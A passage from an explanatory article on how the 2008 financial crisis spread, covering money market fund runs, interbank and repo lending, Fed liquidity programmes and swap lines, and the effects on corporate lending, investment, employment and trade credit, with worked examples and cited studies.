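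2. The bank borrowed the money from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston and pledged the paper as collateral.
3. When the paper fell due, the bank used the proceeds to repay the loan. If the borrower defaulted, the Fed kept the paper and bore the loss.

Duygan-Bump, Parkinson and colleagues report in *How Effective Were the Federal Reserve Emergency Liquidity Facilities?* that the Fed lent $150 billion in the first ten days and had no credit losses. Their main difficulty was separating the effect of this lending on withdrawals from that of the Treasury's guarantee, because both were announced on the same day.

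The researchers dealt with this by comparing funds that could make more or less use of the loans. In a hypothetical example, if withdrawals fell by 8 percentage points at funds with a lot of eligible paper and by 5 points at similar funds with little, the programme's estimated effect would be 3 points. This method is called difference-in-differences. The guarantee was open to both groups, so it should not explain the gap between them. The researchers found a larger improvement at funds that held more eligible paper. Interest rates on eligible paper also fell compared with rates on similar paper that the Fed would not accept.

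This is good evidence that the loans helped, and it is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, although Duygan-Bump and all four coauthors worked for the Fed. The method can't measure the guarantee's effect, because no similar group of funds was excluded from the guarantee. The guarantee probably did more to stop the run, since it covered investors' whole balances, while the loans applied to only one kind of asset.

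Neither measure persuaded funds to start buying commercial paper again. The run had stopped, but fund managers now considered the paper too risky. In late October the Fed therefore began buying three-month paper directly from the companies and banks that issued it, through a separate programme, the Commercial Paper Funding Facility. By early January 2009 the Fed's programmes held $357 billion of commercial paper, or 22.4% of the market. The purchases gave borrowers three months to find new lenders. By October 2009 the Fed's holdings had fallen to $40 billion.

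### Reform, and another run

In 2010 the SEC required money market funds to hold more assets that they could quickly turn into cash. It made larger changes in 2014 (Anadu, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022). It required prime funds for institutions to let their share price move with the market value of their assets. It also allowed all prime funds to charge departing investors a fee of up to 2%, or to block withdrawals for up to ten business days, if the assets they could turn into cash within a week fell below 30% of the total.

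Institutions disliked the new rules, which mostly did not apply to government funds. Cipriani and La Spada found in *Investors' Appetite for Money-Like Assets* that investors moved more than $1 trillion from prime funds to government funds, even though they had to accept a lower return.

The remaining prime funds suffered another run in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. They lost $143 billion in less than three weeks, or 19% of their assets, about the same percentage as in September 2008. The institutional funds among them lost 33%.

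The 2014 rules seem to have made this worse. A fund could block withdrawals once its liquid assets fell below 30% of the total, so an investor in a fund at 31% had reason to leave. Anadu and colleagues cite research that found institutional funds lost about another 1.1% of their assets each day for every 10 percentage points less they held in liquid assets. Investors also left short-term bond funds that had no such rules, so fear of being locked in was not the only cause. The Fed revived its 2008 programme with a wider range of eligible assets and lent about $58 billion, which again appears to have slowed the run.

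In 2023 the SEC removed funds' power to block withdrawals in this way and stopped tying fees to the 30% threshold. It raised the minimum share of assets that funds must be able to turn into cash within a week from 30% to 50%. Institutional prime funds must now generally charge a fee if net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets in a day, so that investors who leave pay the cost of selling assets. The fee reduces the advantage of leaving first, but it has not yet been tested in a crisis like that of 2008.

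The larger change since 2008 is in what the funds own. By late 2025 American money market funds held more than $7 trillion, over four fifths of it in government funds. Government funds hold almost no unsecured company debt, so a company's default can't cause losses at them as Lehman's did at the Reserve fund. They still lend heavily to banks and securities dealers through repos, but with government debt as collateral.

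## Lending between banks and against securities

Banks and securities dealers that lost money market funds as lenders had two other main sources of short-term cash. Banks could borrow from each other without collateral, and both banks and dealers could borrow against securities in the repo market. Borrowing became more expensive in both markets after Lehman failed, but economists disagree about how far either market broke down.

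### The price of a three-month loan

In 2008 the best-known measure of what banks charged each other for loans was Libor. It was an average of the rates at which large banks in London said they could borrow from other banks without collateral, for periods of up to a year.

Libor rose and fell with interest rates in general, so analysts isolated the strain on banks by subtracting the rate on an overnight index swap (OIS). One side of this swap pays a fixed rate and the other pays the average overnight rate over the same period, so the fixed rate is close to the average overnight rate that traders expect. The two sides exchange only the difference, so neither would lose much if the other defaulted. The gap between three-month Libor and the three-month OIS rate is called the Libor-OIS spread.

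Suppose a bank lends $10 million for three months at Libor. It borrows the money overnight, renews that loan every day, and uses a swap to fix the cost. Its profit is the spread between Libor and that fixed cost. In early 2007 the spread was normally 0.08 percentage points, which would earn the bank $2,000. At the October 2008 peak of 3.64 points, it would earn $91,000. In calm times banks would compete for that profit until the spread narrowed. In 2008 they held back because the borrower might fail within three months, or they might not be able to keep renewing their own overnight loans.

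| Date | Libor-OIS spread, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2002 to July 2007 | 0.07 to 0.20 |
| 10 September 2007 | 0.96 |
| 17 March 2008, after the collapse of Bear Stearns | 0.83 |
| 15 September 2008 | Above 1.00 |
| 10 October 2008 | 3.64 |
| End of 2008 | 1.28 |

The range for the calm years comes from the Federal Reserve's *Profits and Balance Sheet Developments at U.S. Commercial Banks in 2008* (2009), and the March figure from the St. Louis Fed (2008). The other figures are from Gorton and Metrick's *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (2012). They describe 15 September as the first day the spread passed one point, but the Fed's account and a table in their own paper show it slightly above one point in late 2007.

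The true spread may have been higher, because regulators later found that some banks had understated their borrowing costs in the Libor survey. Dollar Libor ended in June 2023. Its main replacement is based on overnight repos against US government debt, so it reflects little of the risk banks see in lending to each other.

Investors also began to avoid bonds with no direct link to housing. Top-rated bonds backed by car loans paid slightly less than Libor in early 2007 and up to five percentage points above it in 2008. Gorton and Metrick found that yields on such bonds moved much more closely with the Libor-OIS spread than with an index of subprime mortgage bonds. They present this as a correlation and do not claim that fear about banks caused yields to rise.

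### Fear of the borrower, or a need for cash

A bank may refuse to lend because it thinks the borrower could fail or because it wants to hoard cash for its own needs. Hoarding can spread, because a bank that calls in its loans leaves its borrowers short of cash, and they may then call in theirs. Ritter (2019), in *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, calls this liquidity contagion.

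If lenders fear default and can tell strong borrowers from weak ones, they should lend less to the weak ones or charge them higher rates. If lenders are hoarding cash, they should lend less even to strong borrowers, and the lenders in the worst condition should cut back the most.

Afonso, Kovner and Schoar tested this in *Stressed, Not Frozen* on the federal funds market, where American banks lend each other their balances at the Fed, mostly overnight and without collateral. They identified individual loans from April 2008 to February 2009 using records from Fedwire, the Fed's payment system. Matching these with each bank's accounts gave them a sample of 360 borrowers and 376 lenders.

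Banks lent each other a total of around $200 billion a day both before and after Lehman's bankruptcy. The average interest rate on these loans jumped by more than 0.6 percentage points on 15 September but soon fell back.

Although these totals were steady, borrowing by individual banks changed considerably. A given bank borrowed about 17% less on 15 September than it had in the spring and summer, after allowing for its usual level of borrowing. The decline was about 25% for the largest third of banks. Small banks could still borrow, but they paid interest rates about 0.94 percentage points higher that day.

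Large banks with more bad loans lost the most funding. The study's regression results imply that their borrowing fell by about 39% for each extra percentage point of bad loans, though with a wide margin of error. The study's text gives a drop of only 1% for a bank with noticeably more bad loans than average, which seems to be a mistake. The regression results also show a nearly identical effect in the week of 5 to 11 September, so lenders were apparently already avoiding weak large banks before Lehman went bankrupt.

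The researchers found no sign that banks were hoarding cash. Large lenders with more bad loans were, if anything, more likely to lend on the Monday and Tuesday after the bankruptcy, and they lent to more banks. These lenders may have wanted to look healthy, or to spread their risk.

Interest rates for the largest banks fell steeply after the Fed announced its loan to AIG on 16 September, while small banks continued to pay more. Afonso and colleagues conclude that lenders had begun to doubt that the government would save large banks, and that the AIG rescue reassured them. The amounts borrowed fit this explanation less well than the rates do, because large banks were still borrowing about 23% less than usual in the three weeks after the rescue.

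The researchers call the market stressed rather than frozen because weaker banks lost access to it but most banks could still borrow. Banks that could not find a private lender could use the discount window, through which the Fed lends to them directly. They usually avoid it because borrowing there can look like a sign of trouble. On 15 September, 14 of the 360 banks used it, mainly those with very poor profits.

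The market kept operating, but it may not have met the extra demand for loans. Banks that had relied heavily on repos probably needed to borrow more from other banks that week, and the study found no sign that they managed to. An earlier study of the UK market, covering January 2007 to June 2008, did find evidence of hoarding.

The results also cover only overnight loans, which a bank can decline to renew the next morning. A three-month loan commits the bank for the full term. This difference is probably why overnight lending held up while the three-month Libor-OIS spread rose to record levels.

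### How a higher haircut drains cash

A repo lender holds collateral, so it can respond to fear by asking for a bigger haircut instead of refusing to lend. Copeland, Martin and Walker (2011), in *Repo Runs*, give the example of a dealer with $1 billion of its own money. It buys $1 billion of securities and borrows $950 million against them at a 5% haircut. It spends that on more securities, borrows against those, and so on. The most it can own is

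equity / haircut = $1 billion / 0.05 = $20 billion

If the haircut rises to 10%, the same $1 billion supports only $10 billion of securities. The dealer has to find another $1 billion in cash or sell half of what it owns, even if its securities have not lost any value.

Gorton and Metrick apply the same reasoning to the whole market. If banks borrow $10 trillion through repos with no haircut and the average haircut then rises to 20%, they are $2 trillion short.

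### Was there a run on repo?

Gorton and Metrick collected haircuts on repos between securities dealers for nine kinds of collateral, excluding US government debt. The average haircut rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. They argue that this amounted to a bank run in which lenders withdrew money by raising haircuts.

Their average gives each of the nine kinds of collateral the same weight, because nobody had data on how much of each the dealers used. If lenders stopped accepting one kind entirely, the researchers counted its haircut as 100%, which adds 11 percentage points to the average even if hardly anyone had been using that kind. Haircuts also differed greatly among the nine. In 2008 they averaged 0.9% for highly rated corporate bonds, 17% for highly rated mortgage bonds, and 68% for a group that included subprime securities.

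Copeland and colleagues studied a different part of the market, tri-party repo, in which lenders deal through a clearing bank, as Lehman's lenders did through JPMorgan. Their data cover most of this lending from July 2008 to January 2010. Haircuts on government debt stayed the same, and those on riskier collateral rose only from about 5% to 7%. Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov (2014), in *Sizing Up Repo*, found similar figures in money market funds' regulatory filings.

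| | Repos between dealers | All tri-party repos | Repos from money market funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Gorton and Metrick | Copeland and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
| Collateral | Nine kinds, equally weighted | Riskier collateral | Corporate and asset-backed bonds |
| Haircut before | 0% | 5% | 3% to 4% |
| Haircut later | Nearly 50% | 7% | 5% to 7% |

Copeland and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from who was lending. Dealers know how to sell bonds, so they were willing to keep lending if the haircut was large enough. Many money market funds weren't allowed to keep the long-term bonds they accepted as collateral, and they worried that their own investors would leave. A higher haircut would not have solved either problem, and it was easier to let an overnight loan expire.

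Lehman had 69 tri-party lenders on Monday 8 September, 41 by that Friday and 16 by the following Monday. Yet even on the Friday, its average haircut was only about one percentage point higher than other large dealers', and most of that gap arose because Lehman was pledging riskier collateral. The value of the collateral it posted fell by 26% between Thursday and Friday, partly because Lehman chose to shrink and clients moved their securities elsewhere.

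Krishnamurthy and colleagues also found that before the crisis, money market funds and securities lenders (institutions that lend out shares and bonds and invest the cash they receive as collateral) had provided $196 billion of repos against private asset-backed securities. This was only about 4% of the value of such securities. By early 2009 this lending had fallen by $182 billion, to $14 billion. Over the same period, asset-backed commercial paper shrank by $662 billion.

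The loss of repo funding was small relative to the market but serious for the few firms that bore most of it: Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup. In slides from 2011, Krishnamurthy and colleagues estimated that these firms lost about half of their repo funding.

The findings can be reconciled. Lenders ran from certain kinds of collateral and from certain firms, above all Lehman, while repo lending against government debt continued much as before. Higher haircuts outside the tri-party market may also have redistributed cash among firms more than they reduced the total. Suppose a dealer lends a hedge fund $75 million against $100 million of bonds, a haircut of 25%. It then pledges the same bonds to a money market fund at a haircut of 7% and receives $93 million. This leaves the hedge fund short of cash and the dealer with $18 million more than it lent.

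Lending by the Fed also helped keep the tri-party market calm. On 14 September the Fed widened the range of collateral it accepted from securities dealers in its overnight lending programme, and dealers sharply increased their borrowing from the programme after Lehman's bankruptcy. Tri-party lending fell most in early October, as dealers began to borrow less from the Fed. Without the programme, there might have been a wider run.

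The largest gap in the evidence concerns repo outside the tri-party market, which Copeland and colleagues estimate at about 60% of dealers' repo borrowing. Researchers know how haircuts changed in parts of that market but not how much lending disappeared. ICMA, a trade body for bond markets, says Gorton and Metrick's calculations have "fundamental flaws". Gorton and Metrick's index is indeed a poor guide to how much cash was withdrawn in total, but it is good evidence of how hard it became to borrow against the riskiest bonds.

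### Forced sales and falling prices

A firm that cannot meet a higher haircut has to sell assets. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (2009), by Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen, shows two ways such sales can lead to more sales. In a loss spiral, a fall in prices reduces a firm's equity, so it has to sell securities, which pushes prices down further. In a margin spiral, lenders may raise haircuts after a price fall because they can't tell whether the securities have become worse investments or are just short of buyers, and the higher haircuts can force more sales.

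Suppose a dealer owns $100 billion of bonds and has $10 billion of equity, which is just enough for a 10% haircut. The bonds then lose 2% of their value, and lenders raise the haircut to 12.5%. Every $10 billion of bonds the dealer sells lowers their price by another 0.5%. The table shows the result in billions of dollars.

| Round | Bonds owned | Equity | Most it can own | Must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
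| 1 | 98.0 | 8.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 62.9 | 6.9 | 55.3 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 55.1 | 6.7 | 53.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 53.6 | 6.7 | 53.3 | 0.3 |

An initial loss of $2 billion forces the dealer to sell about $43 billion of bonds. If the haircut had stayed at 10%, the dealer would have sold about $28 billion. The result also depends heavily on how many buyers there are. If there were so few that each sale lowered prices five times as much, the dealer would end up with less than $4 billion of bonds and almost no equity.

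The sales also hurt firms that have no dealings with the dealer. Another firm with the same amount of the same bonds would lose about $2 billion more because of the sales. The forced sales turn the firms' common exposure into contagion. If the second firm then defaults, its lenders lose money too. Ritter calculates how much capital would be enough to keep a small shock from spreading through forced sales and defaults together.

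Cash reserves can stop the process at the start. If the dealer had another $4.25 billion of equity in cash, it could meet the new haircut in the first round without selling any bonds.

### Dollars for banks abroad

Many European banks had bought American mortgage bonds and other dollar assets with short-term dollar loans. When lenders withdrew in 2008, these banks needed dollars, which their own central banks could not create. The Fed supplied them through swap lines:

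1. The Fed gives a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for the same value of its currency.
2. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to banks in its own country, against collateral.
3. On an agreed date, the two central banks reverse the exchange at the original rate, and the foreign central bank pays interest.

If the European Central Bank (ECB) borrows $10 billion when a euro is worth $1.40, it gives the Fed about €7.1 billion. If the euro then falls to $1.25, the ECB still returns $10 billion, so the Fed takes no exchange-rate risk. If a European bank fails to repay dollars the ECB lent it, the ECB bears the loss.

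The Fed had opened swap lines with the ECB and the Swiss National Bank in December 2007. Three days after Lehman's bankruptcy, it added the central banks of Britain, Japan and Canada, and eventually 14 central banks had lines. In mid-October it removed the borrowing limits for four of the largest. Borrowing peaked at more than $580 billion in December 2008. The Fed lost no money on the lines.

The Libor-OIS spread began to fall just as the Fed lifted the limits on its swap lines. That doesn't prove the lines caused the fall, because governments were also putting capital into banks and guaranteeing their debts that week. But the lines did reach banks that could not easily have borrowed dollars any other way. In 2013 the Fed and five other central banks made their swap lines permanent, and they used them heavily in March 2020.

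### Repo safeguards in 2026

Regulators have fixed some of the weaknesses that made repo lending dangerous in 2008. Clearing banks give dealers credit during the day, which had exposed JPMorgan to Lehman. Reforms after the crisis aimed to cut this credit to no more than 10% of the tri-party repo market. Large banks must now hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis.

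Repo lending can still seize up. In September 2019 overnight rates briefly jumped from about 2% to as high as 10%, and the Fed had to lend. In 2021 the Fed set up a permanent programme, the Standing Repo Facility, that offers overnight loans to dealers and some banks. The Fed removed the overall limit on these loans in December 2025. The programme accepts as collateral only government debt and bonds issued or guaranteed by government-backed housing agencies, so it would not have helped a dealer borrow against the private mortgage bonds that lenders refused in 2008.

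A minimum haircut would address the margin spiral more directly. Copeland and colleagues give the example of a haircut that would otherwise be 5% in good times and 25% in a crisis. With a minimum of 15%, borrowers would take on less debt in good times, and the haircut would rise by 10 percentage points in a crisis instead of 20. They doubt this would help much in the tri-party market, where haircuts hardly moved. International regulators have recommended minimum haircuts for some loans to hedge funds and similar borrowers, but not for loans against government bonds.

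That exemption matters because hedge funds now borrow heavily against US government debt. In a 2022 pilot survey, the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research found that more than 70% of such repos outside clearing houses had no haircut. If lenders began to require a haircut of even 2%, a fund borrowing against $50 billion of bonds would have to find $1 billion in cash. The clearing rules due to take effect in June 2027 should move many of these loans into clearing houses, which require margin.

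## How the credit squeeze reached ordinary companies

On 26 September 2008 the tyre maker Goodyear borrowed $600 million from its banks, partly because it had $360 million stuck in the Reserve Primary Fund. Goodyear could still pay its bills because it already had a credit line, a bank's promise to lend up to a set amount on request. Most companies had no money in the fund, but the squeeze reached them through banks that had lost funding and were making fewer loans.

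### Fewer new loans, but more borrowing

Ivashina and Scharfstein (2010), in *Bank lending during the financial crisis of 2008*, measured the fall in lending using a database of large American corporate loans. Nearly all were syndicated, meaning that one or more lead banks arranged them and shared them with other lenders. The table gives new loans in billions of dollars. Here, investment loans fund working capital and general business purposes, and restructuring loans fund takeovers, buyouts and share repurchases.

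| Quarter | All new loans | Investment loans | Restructuring loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2007, the peak | 701.5 | 231.4 | 404.4 |
| July to September 2008 | 281.4 | 76.4 | 164.4 |
| October to December 2008 | 150.2 | 65.5 | 65.8 |

New lending fell by 47% in the last quarter of 2008, but investment loans fell by only 14%. Most of the decline in investment loans had come earlier, in the year after the mortgage market collapsed.

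Yet the business loans on American banks' books grew by about $100 billion between September and mid-October 2008, from around $1.5 trillion. Some commentators at the time took the growth as a sign that banks were still lending normally. Ivashina and Scharfstein explained it with a simple identity:

loans outstanding = loans outstanding before + new loans + amounts drawn on credit lines − repayments

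New loans were falling, so companies must have been drawing more on their credit lines or repaying less. News reports alone showed 34 companies drawing $26.8 billion between mid-August and December. The researchers found no such reports for the three months before that.

Many of these companies wanted the money as a precaution. Duke Energy already had about $1 billion in cash and drew another $1 billion. The recruitment company Monster Worldwide described its credit line as an insurance policy and drew nearly all of it. The loans were often cheap, because the companies had agreed the terms before the crisis. Of 20 companies in the sample with ratings below investment grade, 13 could borrow at less than the going rate for such borrowers.

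Ivashina and Scharfstein call this a run by borrowers. Like an investor in a money market fund, a company had reason to act before others did, drawing on its credit line because its bank might later be unable to lend. At the end of 2007, companies had about $1.4 trillion in unused credit lines from banks. The growth in business loans stopped soon after 14 October 2008, when the government put capital into large banks and began guaranteeing their new debt.

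#### Which banks cut lending most

Lending can fall because banks refuse loans or because companies want fewer of them. The United States had been in recession since December 2007, and many companies had less reason to borrow. To separate the two causes, Ivashina and Scharfstein compared 38 lenders that funded themselves differently. If weaker demand explained the whole fall, a lender's own funding should not have affected how much its lending fell.

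Lenders that relied more on deposits cut their lending less. Deposits, many of them insured, were more stable than repos or commercial paper. From August 2008, a lender with an average share of deposits arranged about 35% fewer loans a month than in the previous year. The regression results imply a fall of about 49% for a lender whose deposit share was one standard deviation below average, and 21% for one whose share was one standard deviation above.

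A second comparison was based on Lehman's own promises to lend. When it failed, Lehman had about $30 billion of undrawn credit lines, many of them shared with other banks. Suppose Lehman and JPMorgan had each promised a company half of a $300 million credit line. If the company drew $100 million before the bankruptcy, each bank would lend $50 million. If it drew the same amount afterwards, JPMorgan would have to lend all of it. The company would also have more reason to draw after the bankruptcy, because it could count on only JPMorgan's $150 million. FairPoint Communications drew $200 million on the day Lehman filed for bankruptcy and cited Lehman's role in its loans as a reason.

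Ivashina and Scharfstein sorted banks into four groups by how many of their credit lines they shared with Lehman. Over the year to the end of 2008, the average amount drawn rose by $174 million among borrowers from the most exposed banks and by $56 million among borrowers from the least exposed. The most exposed banks also cut new lending more. Companies had already received their ordinary loans in full, and sharing those loans with Lehman had no such effect. This suggests that borrowers' demand for cash caused the cuts more than the banks' ties to Lehman did.

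Demand for loans might still have fallen more among customers of banks with few deposits. This is less likely because the results held for commercial banks alone and for investment loans alone, but Ivashina and Scharfstein concede that they could not rule it out.

### Jobs at firms with weaker banks

In *The collapse in bank lending in 2008-09 led directly to falling employment*, Chodorow-Reich (2014) matched the borrowing records of more than 2,000 nonfinancial firms with confidential government data on how many people they employed.

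Two similar manufacturers in the same county might always have borrowed from different banks, one that later lost heavily on mortgages and one that was healthier. If the recession alone caused job losses, both manufacturers should have cut about the same number of jobs. If the weaker bank's customer cut more, the likely reason is that it could not get credit.

This comparison works only under two conditions. First, firms must find it hard to switch banks, or the first manufacturer would have gone to the second one's bank. Chodorow-Reich found that a firm was seven times as likely to borrow from its previous lender as it would have been if past relationships did not matter. Second, the banks' troubles must have come from somewhere other than their corporate customers, or the banks might have been weak because their borrowers were already failing. The second condition is plausible because the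 trouble in 2008 began with mortgages.

Chodorow-Reich measured the health of a firm's lenders in four ways:

- how much they lent to other companies during the crisis
- how many loans they had shared with Lehman
- how closely their share prices moved with an index of mortgage securities
- selected items from their accounts, chosen to leave out the effects of their corporate lending

The four measures were only weakly related but gave similar results. Firms with less healthy lenders were less likely to get a loan after Lehman failed, and paid more if they did. An improvement of two standard deviations in lender health raised a firm's employment a year later by 4.75 percentage points, or 19 jobs at a company with 400 workers.

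Several checks support the result. Customers of strong and weak banks operated in industries and counties with nearly identical job losses. The estimated effect on borrowing did not change after controlling for fixed differences between borrowers, including unrecorded ones. The two groups had also fared similarly in the 2001 recession, so the weak banks' customers were not simply firms that suffer more in any downturn.

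The effect was large at small and medium-sized firms but not clearly detectable at the largest. Big companies are easier for a new lender to assess, and many can sell bonds directly to investors.

Chodorow-Reich estimates that the loss of credit caused between a third and a half of the fall in employment at the sample's small and medium-sized firms in the year after Lehman's bankruptcy. This estimate is less certain than the comparison between firms because it assumes that the squeeze did not affect firms with the healthiest lenders. As Chodorow-Reich acknowledges in the *Online Appendix to The Employment Effects of Credit Market Disruptions*, these firms may have won customers from competitors that could not borrow, which would make the estimate too high. They may also have lost sales because workers elsewhere had lost their jobs, which would make it too low.

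Using a different method, Mehrotra and Sergeyev (2021) find in *Financial shocks, firm credit and the Great Recession* that tighter credit for firms explains at most 18% of the fall in American employment during the recession, mainly because firms created fewer new jobs. Their estimate is smaller than Chodorow-Reich's, but the two are compatible because theirs covers the whole economy, including the large employers where Chodorow-Reich found no clear effect. By both estimates, at least half of the job losses had other causes, such as falling sales.

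### Debt that fell due at the wrong time

A bank's troubles during a crisis affect a company with a large debt to repay sooner than one that does not need to borrow. Almeida, Campello and colleagues (2009), in *Corporate Debt Maturity and the Real Effects of the 2007 Credit Crisis*, used this difference to measure how much a credit shortage reduces investment.

In late 2007, the car rental company Dollar Thrifty had 34% of its long-term debt due within a year, while its competitor Avis Budget had less than 1%. Both companies had taken on most of that debt years earlier, when neither could have known that credit would be scarce in 2008, so the difference in due dates was partly luck.

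The researchers found 86 companies with more than 20% of their long-term debt due in 2008. They matched each with a company that had little debt due that year but was in the same industry and credit rating category, and was similar in size, debt, cash and profits. They then compared both groups' investment in the first nine months of 2007 with the same period in 2008.

Quarterly investment by the companies with debt due fell from 7.8% to 5.7% of the value of their buildings and equipment, while investment by the matched companies hardly changed. After a correction for imperfect matches, the estimated effect was 2.5 percentage points, or about a third of normal investment. It was 3.4 points among companies that relied more on long-term debt. The same test showed no effect in any year from 2001 to 2006, so a large repayment seems to reduce investment only when credit is scarce.

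Companies with "smart CEOs" might have seen the crisis coming and refinanced early, leaving worse-run companies with debt due in 2008. To test this, the researchers sorted companies by their repayment schedules at the end of 2005. The effect was smaller but still 1.4 points.

Almeida and colleagues also made a rough estimate of how 77 of the companies found the money.

| Source of money | Share of the debt due in 2008 |
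|---|---|
| Cash reserves | About 40% |
| Lower investment | About 12% |
| Fewer share repurchases | About 10% |
| Smaller inventories | 7% |
| Lower dividends | 1% |
| Everything else, such as asset sales and lower labour costs | 29% |

The companies paid off more than three times as much of the debt with cash as they did by cutting investment. They had started with more cash than most companies, so an average company in the same position might have had to cut investment more.

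### What a cash reserve was worth

In *Costly External Finance, Corporate Investment, and the Subprime Mortgage Credit Crisis*, Duchin, Ozbas and Sensoy (2009) tested the value of cash directly by comparing how much 3,668 listed American companies invested in the year before July 2007 and the year after. The sample excluded financial firms and utilities.

A company may hold little cash because its business is already failing, which would also explain why it invests less. The researchers therefore used each company's cash holdings from a year before the crisis began, and adjusted for its profits and stock market value. Their main result was

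change in quarterly investment = −0.179 + 0.0049 × cash

Investment and cash are percentages of the company's total assets. Average investment was about 1.7% of assets a quarter, so a company with no cash cut its investment by about a tenth. A company with the average cash holding of 19% cut investment by about half that, and one with 36.5% did not cut it.

The link between cash and investment was stronger for companies in industries that usually depend on outside money. Companies with more debt due within a year, after subtracting their cash, also tended to cut investment more, but long-term debt did not predict cuts. So two companies with the same total debt could fare very differently depending on when it was due.

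The researchers again looked for the same pattern at other times. Cash did not protect investment in any of the four years before the crisis, or after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which hurt demand much more than lending. Companies' cash holdings from as long as four years before the crisis still predicted which of them would keep investing during it.

Neither this study nor the one by Almeida and colleagues measures the effect of Lehman's failure. Both treat August 2007 as the start of the crisis, and nearly all their results come from before September 2008. When Duchin and colleagues extended their data to March 2009, they found that investment fell further, but the effect of cash was only about a third as large and no longer statistically significant.

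Two things may explain why the link between companies' cash reserves and their investment was weaker after Lehman failed. Sales prospects had become so poor that many companies no longer wanted to invest, however much cash they had. Companies had also spent some of their reserves, with average cash holdings falling from 19.0% of assets in mid-2006 to 15.8% in mid-2008, so the earlier figures were a less reliable guide to which companies still had cash. The evidence that cash protected investment is strong for the first year of the crisis but weak for the months after Lehman. For those months, Chodorow-Reich's results are better evidence that access to money still mattered.

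### Unpaid bills between companies

Companies also lend to each other. A supplier that delivers parts today and lets its customer pay in 60 days is giving trade credit. Bocola and Bornstein note in *The Macroeconomics of Trade Credit* that suppliers are the main source of short-term finance for firms in most countries. If a customer doesn't pay, the supplier may be unable to pay its own suppliers, so a shortage of money can spread among companies that don't borrow from the same bank.

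*Credit chains*, by the economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and John Moore, models how one firm's shortage of cash can cause losses at its supplier. In their example, firm A has ordered 100 specialised parts from firm B at $1 each but can pay for only 60. B sells the other 40 for 50 cents each, because nobody else has much use for them. B ends up with $80 instead of $100.

Suppose B has also ordered $100 of parts from C on the same terms and was relying on A's money to pay for them. B can buy only $80 worth, and C sells the other $20 worth at half price. C loses $10, the next supplier loses $5, and so on. In a long chain the losses add up to almost $40, twice what B lost. If B had kept $20 in reserve, it could have paid C in full, and the total loss would have been $20.

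Parts made for one customer are worth less to anyone else, so the chain itself destroys value here, unlike in Eisenberg and Noe's clearing model.

Kiyotaki and Moore point out that the wrong firm bears the risk. If A had owed its money to a "deep pocket", a lender with plenty of cash, the later defaults would not have happened. But B may be the only firm that can make A pay, because it can threaten to stop supplying parts that A can't buy elsewhere. An outsider who bought the debt could not make that threat, so B cannot easily sell the debt or borrow against it. B also could not cancel what A owes it against what it owes C, because A and C are different firms.

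Bocola and Bornstein are more optimistic about trade credit. In their model, a supplier can take a customer's unpaid bill to a bank and receive most of the money early. Trade credit can then soften a shock or make it worse. It is more likely to soften one when banks are healthy than in a crisis like that of autumn 2008.

#### Evidence from real supply chains

Tor Jacobson and Erik von Schedvin tested whether corporate failures spread to suppliers through unpaid bills in *Trade Credit and the Propagation of Corporate Failure*. They used Swedish bankruptcy records that show how much failed companies owed each supplier. Suppliers with larger losses were more likely to go bankrupt themselves. When a customer fails, a supplier can lose both the money it is owed and the customer's future orders, and the researchers found signs of both effects.

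Frédéric Boissay and Reint Gropp studied late and missed payments among French companies. Firms that ran short of money and could not easily borrow were more likely to leave their suppliers unpaid, which passed part of the shortage up the supply chain. The missed payments tended to stop at large companies with plenty of cash or access to financial markets. These companies in effect lent to their struggling customers by waiting for their money.

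### Where a shortage of money stops

A shock stops spreading through unpaid bills when it reaches a firm that can pay without being paid first. For any firm on a given date, the condition is

cash + credit it can draw + money that still arrives ≥ payments due

Suppose a supplier expects $11 million from customers this month and owes $10 million. If a customer fails to pay $4 million, the supplier is $3 million short. It can still pay everyone on time if it has $3 million in the bank or on a usable credit line. If it has only $1 million, it leaves $2 million of bills unpaid, and its own suppliers may then be unable to pay their bills.

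The condition applies to companies in quite different businesses. Goodyear met it with a credit line, and many of the companies with debt due in 2008 met it largely with cash. Small firms with weak banks had more trouble meeting it because they could borrow less. A credit line is less dependable than cash because the bank may be unable to lend, as FairPoint's experience with Lehman had shown.

Even when the condition is met, the supplier still loses $4 million if the customer never pays. A firm may also find the money by cancelling orders for new equipment, as some of the companies Almeida and colleagues studied probably did. It then pays its lenders and suppliers on time, but the equipment maker loses a sale.

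## Why the type of business did not settle how much harm a failure did

A firm's type of business did not determine how much harm its failure did. If it had, failed investment banks would all have done similar damage, and an insurer or a savings bank would have done a different amount. The table compares Lehman with four other firms that failed or nearly failed.

| Firm | Assets | Short-term funding | Main links to other firms | Markets at the time | Official support |
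|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexel Burnham Lambert, investment bank, February 1990 | $28 billion | Commercial paper, bank loans | Junk bond trading | Junk bonds weak, most others calm | Help with winding down, no public money |
| Bear Stearns, investment bank, March 2008 | Nearly $400 billion | Repos, hedge funds' cash | Repos, derivatives, prime brokerage | Strained | Fed loans and a sale to JPMorgan |
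| Lehman, investment bank, September 2008 | $639 billion | Repos, commercial paper | Repos, derivatives, prime brokerage | Strained | None for the parent, overnight loans for the broker-dealer |
| AIG, insurer, September 2008 | $1.06 trillion | Securities lending, commercial paper | CDS sold to large banks | Panic | Fed loans and Treasury capital |
| Washington Mutual, savings bank, September 2008 | $328 billion | Deposits | Bondholders | Panic | Seizure and sale, with depositors protected |

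Comparing five firms can show whether the type of business is enough to predict the outcome, but not how much each difference mattered, because the firms differ in several ways at once.

### Two other investment banks

Drexel Burnham Lambert specialised in junk bonds, the high-yield debt of companies with low credit ratings. Fortune's *The Last Days of Drexel Burnham* (1990) put Drexel's capital at $1.4 billion at the end of 1988, when it arranged half of all new junk bonds. A year later its executives were struggling to renew $300 million of commercial paper. According to stories.finance's *Unwinding Drexel's Swap Dealer After Bankruptcy*, Citibank cut off Drexel's credit line, and the parent company took cash out of its broker-dealer to repay its own debts until the SEC stopped it. Drexel filed for bankruptcy on 13 February 1990, after defaulting on about $100 million of loans.

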